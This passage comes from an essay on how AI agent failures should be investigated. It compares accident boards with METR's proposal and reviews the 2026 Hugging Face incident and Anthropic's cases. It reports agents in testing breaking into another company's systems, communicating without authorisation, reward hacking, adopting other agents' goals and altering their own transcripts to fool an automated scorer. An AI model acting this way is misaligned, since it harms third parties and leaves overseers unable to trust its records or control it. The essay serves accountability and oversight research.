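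A tool can still help by ruling out the causes it covers. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a car would not drive up a ramp because it treated the slope as an obstacle. Their tool showed that object recognition was not the cause. Further analysis found that the planning software was also reading unfiltered lidar data. The tool's causal graph did not include the planning software, so the tool could not have identified it as the cause.

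Automated tools for diagnosing AI agent failures often consider only the agents themselves as possible causes. Kong and colleagues' error types include a group called "specification issues", but one example is an agent that departs from its assigned role, which is a failure to follow a specification. A model that has to choose an agent will choose one even if the user's request was contradictory or a tool returned the wrong file. If the model names the right agent in 55% of the failures that agents cause, but three failures in ten have some other cause, it will be right in only about 39% of all cases.

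Investigators should therefore rule out the evaluator (the program or person that judged the run a failure) and the environment before they look for an agent at fault. Jarmak's finding that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system supports this order. If a script reports that the office agent deleted the 2024 invoices, someone should first check the server for them, because the script may have searched the wrong folder. If the invoices are gone, an engineer can do the same task by hand in a copy of the environment, with the same tools and permissions. If the invoices disappear again, the agent may have done nothing wrong.

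## Who should investigate AI agents, and with what access?

An engineer needs a copy of the office agent's tools, files and permissions to rule out the environment as the cause. Investigators also need the model and a full record of what the agent did to test the agent. The developer usually holds all of these, so it can decide who investigates and what they see. Aircraft makers would have similar power if governments had not given crash investigations to independent accident boards.

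### What makes accident boards effective

The NTSB, which investigated Uber's crash in Tempe, is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. It doesn't write safety rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend when it investigates a crash. It can subpoena records, inspect wreckage and take parts away for testing, so a carmaker cannot limit an inquiry to the period or component it chooses.

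Manufacturers still take part because they know their machines best. The board invites them to join as "parties" and supply engineers, who work under its supervision. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party, and the board writes the conclusions itself. A company that publishes evidence without permission can lose its party status. One weakness is that the board relies on technical help from companies that may have caused the accident.

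The board looks for causes and leaves liability to the courts. US law bars the board's accident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and witnesses one less reason to withhold information. Lawyers can still obtain many of the same facts in other ways.

### METR's proposal

AI agents have no comparable board. On 28 July 2026 the nonprofit METR proposed how outside researchers could investigate serious cases of misbehaviour. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones.

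Investigators would first establish what happened, which models were involved, and what conditions and safeguards were in place. They would trace how the agents' reasoning changed and check whether the agents deceived people or worked with each other. They would also test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators would then look for the behaviour's origin in training. They would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

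To investigate an incident, researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or recreate the incident, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would also retrain a model with some of the data removed.

Such retraining is a counterfactual test, like Anthropic's experiment with extra exercises for Mythos 5. Researchers would compare a version trained on the suspect tasks with one trained without them. They would need several training runs of each version, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. They would also need to compare the versions' skills, since a model trained on fewer tasks might do less harm only because it is less capable.

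### From security incident to misalignment

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had already noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after one of its servers failed. Its security team blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

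That repair resembled AECL's new switch for the Therac-25, which addressed one suspected weakness and left other causes in place. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the activity implied about the models' alignment, and that the leaders handling the response did not know how significant the communication between agents was. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

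OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, also focused on security. In it, the company argued that models with such skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. By 26 August, OpenAI was describing four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way), persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals.

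There is good evidence that difficult tasks contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that were stuck may have kept running for longer, which could explain part of the difference.

The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. The rewards then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. Retraining without those rewards would test this directly, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention such an experiment.

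### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the limits on their work. The table compares their access with the access METR had proposed.

| | METR's proposal | Inquiry at OpenAI |
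|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |
| Transcripts | Complete, or environments that recreate the incident | About 1,300, nearly all from one week |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Running the models | Every model involved | Only the model behind about 5% of the agents |
| Training | Searches of the data and retraining without parts of it | Out of scope |

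OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although the unauthorised communication had begun in May and agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was reasonable given how many tasks were impossible, but it also directs attention away from the model. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

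The biggest gap in access for the investigators at OpenAI was the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution and kept the evidence intact, but it ruled out resampling, so the investigators had to rely mainly on what the agents had written and done. When Anthropic resampled its models after its own incidents, it reversed much of its first diagnosis.

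Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Written reasoning can be a rationalisation, but it is unlikely to include a false admission that a step is wrong. The agents' reasoning is therefore evidence against the explanation that false information misled them.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample would tend to miss agents that had communicated with the others but had not joined the attack. On their third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the main communication channel. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding had "shifted greatly" (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

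Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. A one-million-token transcript is roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read, and many were several times longer. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it.

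OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

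The investigators also worried that their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An accident board has less reason to worry, because companies cannot refuse its investigations. Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, which had its own interests at stake, chose both the investigators and what they saw.

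### Records that agents can alter

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had altered at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that the recorded actions were false in places. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its virtual computer had been reset.

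A broken sensor can put false data in a robot's log, but not to pass a test. In the cases the investigators examined, the agents' deception targeted the automated scorer, not people. Some later accounts blurred this distinction. Common Dreams, for example, reported legal scholars as saying that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protecting the systems that record them as critical to security. One model is the draft standard for robot recorders, which lets data flow only from the robot to the recorder. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a log on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach. Investigators could then check the agent's transcript against that log. Without it, even the full records that Ezell and colleagues want developers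 to keep could mislead investigators.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic gave METR more time to investigate the four incidents involving its own models. The agreement it announced on 9 September runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

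The agreement produced a result before METR had reported anything. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed, and this led it to the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious, which is reassuring, although the reviewer was again one of the company's own models.

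Eight weeks after the announcement was 4 November, and METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no report on the incidents. The work may have started after the announcement, or the two sides may have extended it, so the delay is weak evidence about what METR found.

Terms can differ even between two projects with the same company. Anthropic could veto publication of a separate review of its risk report, or redact any part of the review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could not check its claims against the underlying records.

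Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this arrangement, since it is working towards becoming such an evaluator. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also find that company harder to criticise.

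A government body can investigate without depending on the company, but it may have to explain its own mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute investigated Mythos 5's attack independently of Anthropic, and the two published their findings together. But the attack happened during the institute's own test, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. It has since stopped doing so. An accident board would not have been involved in running the test.

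Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that even independent auditors need agreed methods to check a company's work against, and that none exist yet for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can examine it. Anthropic did this for one incident by releasing Mythos 5's transcript.

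### "Rogue" agents and management decisions

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to centring any investigation on the model. They argue that a model's output results from human decisions, and that inquiries into why it misbehaved "risk building the company's defense for it". They worry that a machine would take the blame for its managers, the reverse of Elish's "moral crumple zone".

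They list the decisions OpenAI made over 64 days. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The company resumed testing on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had gained administrator access to one of its servers. It confirmed its models' role in the attack on 20 July but found a copy still running on 29 July. The computer scientist Cal Newport likewise blames OpenAI's sloppiness, and says that agents in such a test are built to break into systems.

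The opposing argument is that managers cannot choose the right repair without knowing what the model tends to do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls investigating these tendencies "model forensics" and argues that a harmful action is not enough to show misalignment. Researchers found a benign explanation in most earlier cases they examined closely. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* considers this case a clear example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend.

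The attack in July would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, whatever the models' tendencies. It probably would not have happened either if the models had given up when their tasks proved impossible, even with the same weak controls. Investigators would therefore have to examine the managers to explain why alerts were ignored, and the models to learn whether the next one would have the same habit. The inquiry at OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, so Nguyen and colleagues are right that it could not determine what part management played.

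Official inquiries may fill that gap. Nguyen and colleagues list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general among those now looking into the incident. Chris Painter testified about it at a Senate subcommittee hearing in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Attorneys general can compel a company to produce documents, but they are looking for violations of the law, which gives the company's staff a reason to say little. METR is looking for causes but cannot compel anyone, whereas an accident board looks for causes and has the power to compel.

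### What the law requires

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require machines that adapt their own behaviour and work with some autonomy to record the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems. These data must be kept for a year, and a log of safety software versions must remain available for five. Authorities can request the records to check that a machine meets the rules. In the warehouse, the records could show whether someone had changed the robot's safety software before the robot hit the rack.

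Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. It must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU's "digital omnibus" package moves the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before then.

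Since August 2025, the Act has also placed a separate reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, OpenAI has already reported another incident, involving a German wiki, under an EU reporting requirement, and the United States has no equivalent federal law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. This power comes closest to the access METR wants. But the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it may not reach an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

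Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to the accident-board model. It provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving driverless vehicles without assigning blame or liability, and it lets the government require companies to collect and share data. The government aims to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. The Act applies only to vehicles, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that deletes files or attacks a website.

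In July 2026, six members of the US House of Representatives proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models (Reuters, 2026). The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. Auditors can find weak controls before an incident, but investigators would still need the transcripts, the model and its training records to find the cause afterwards.
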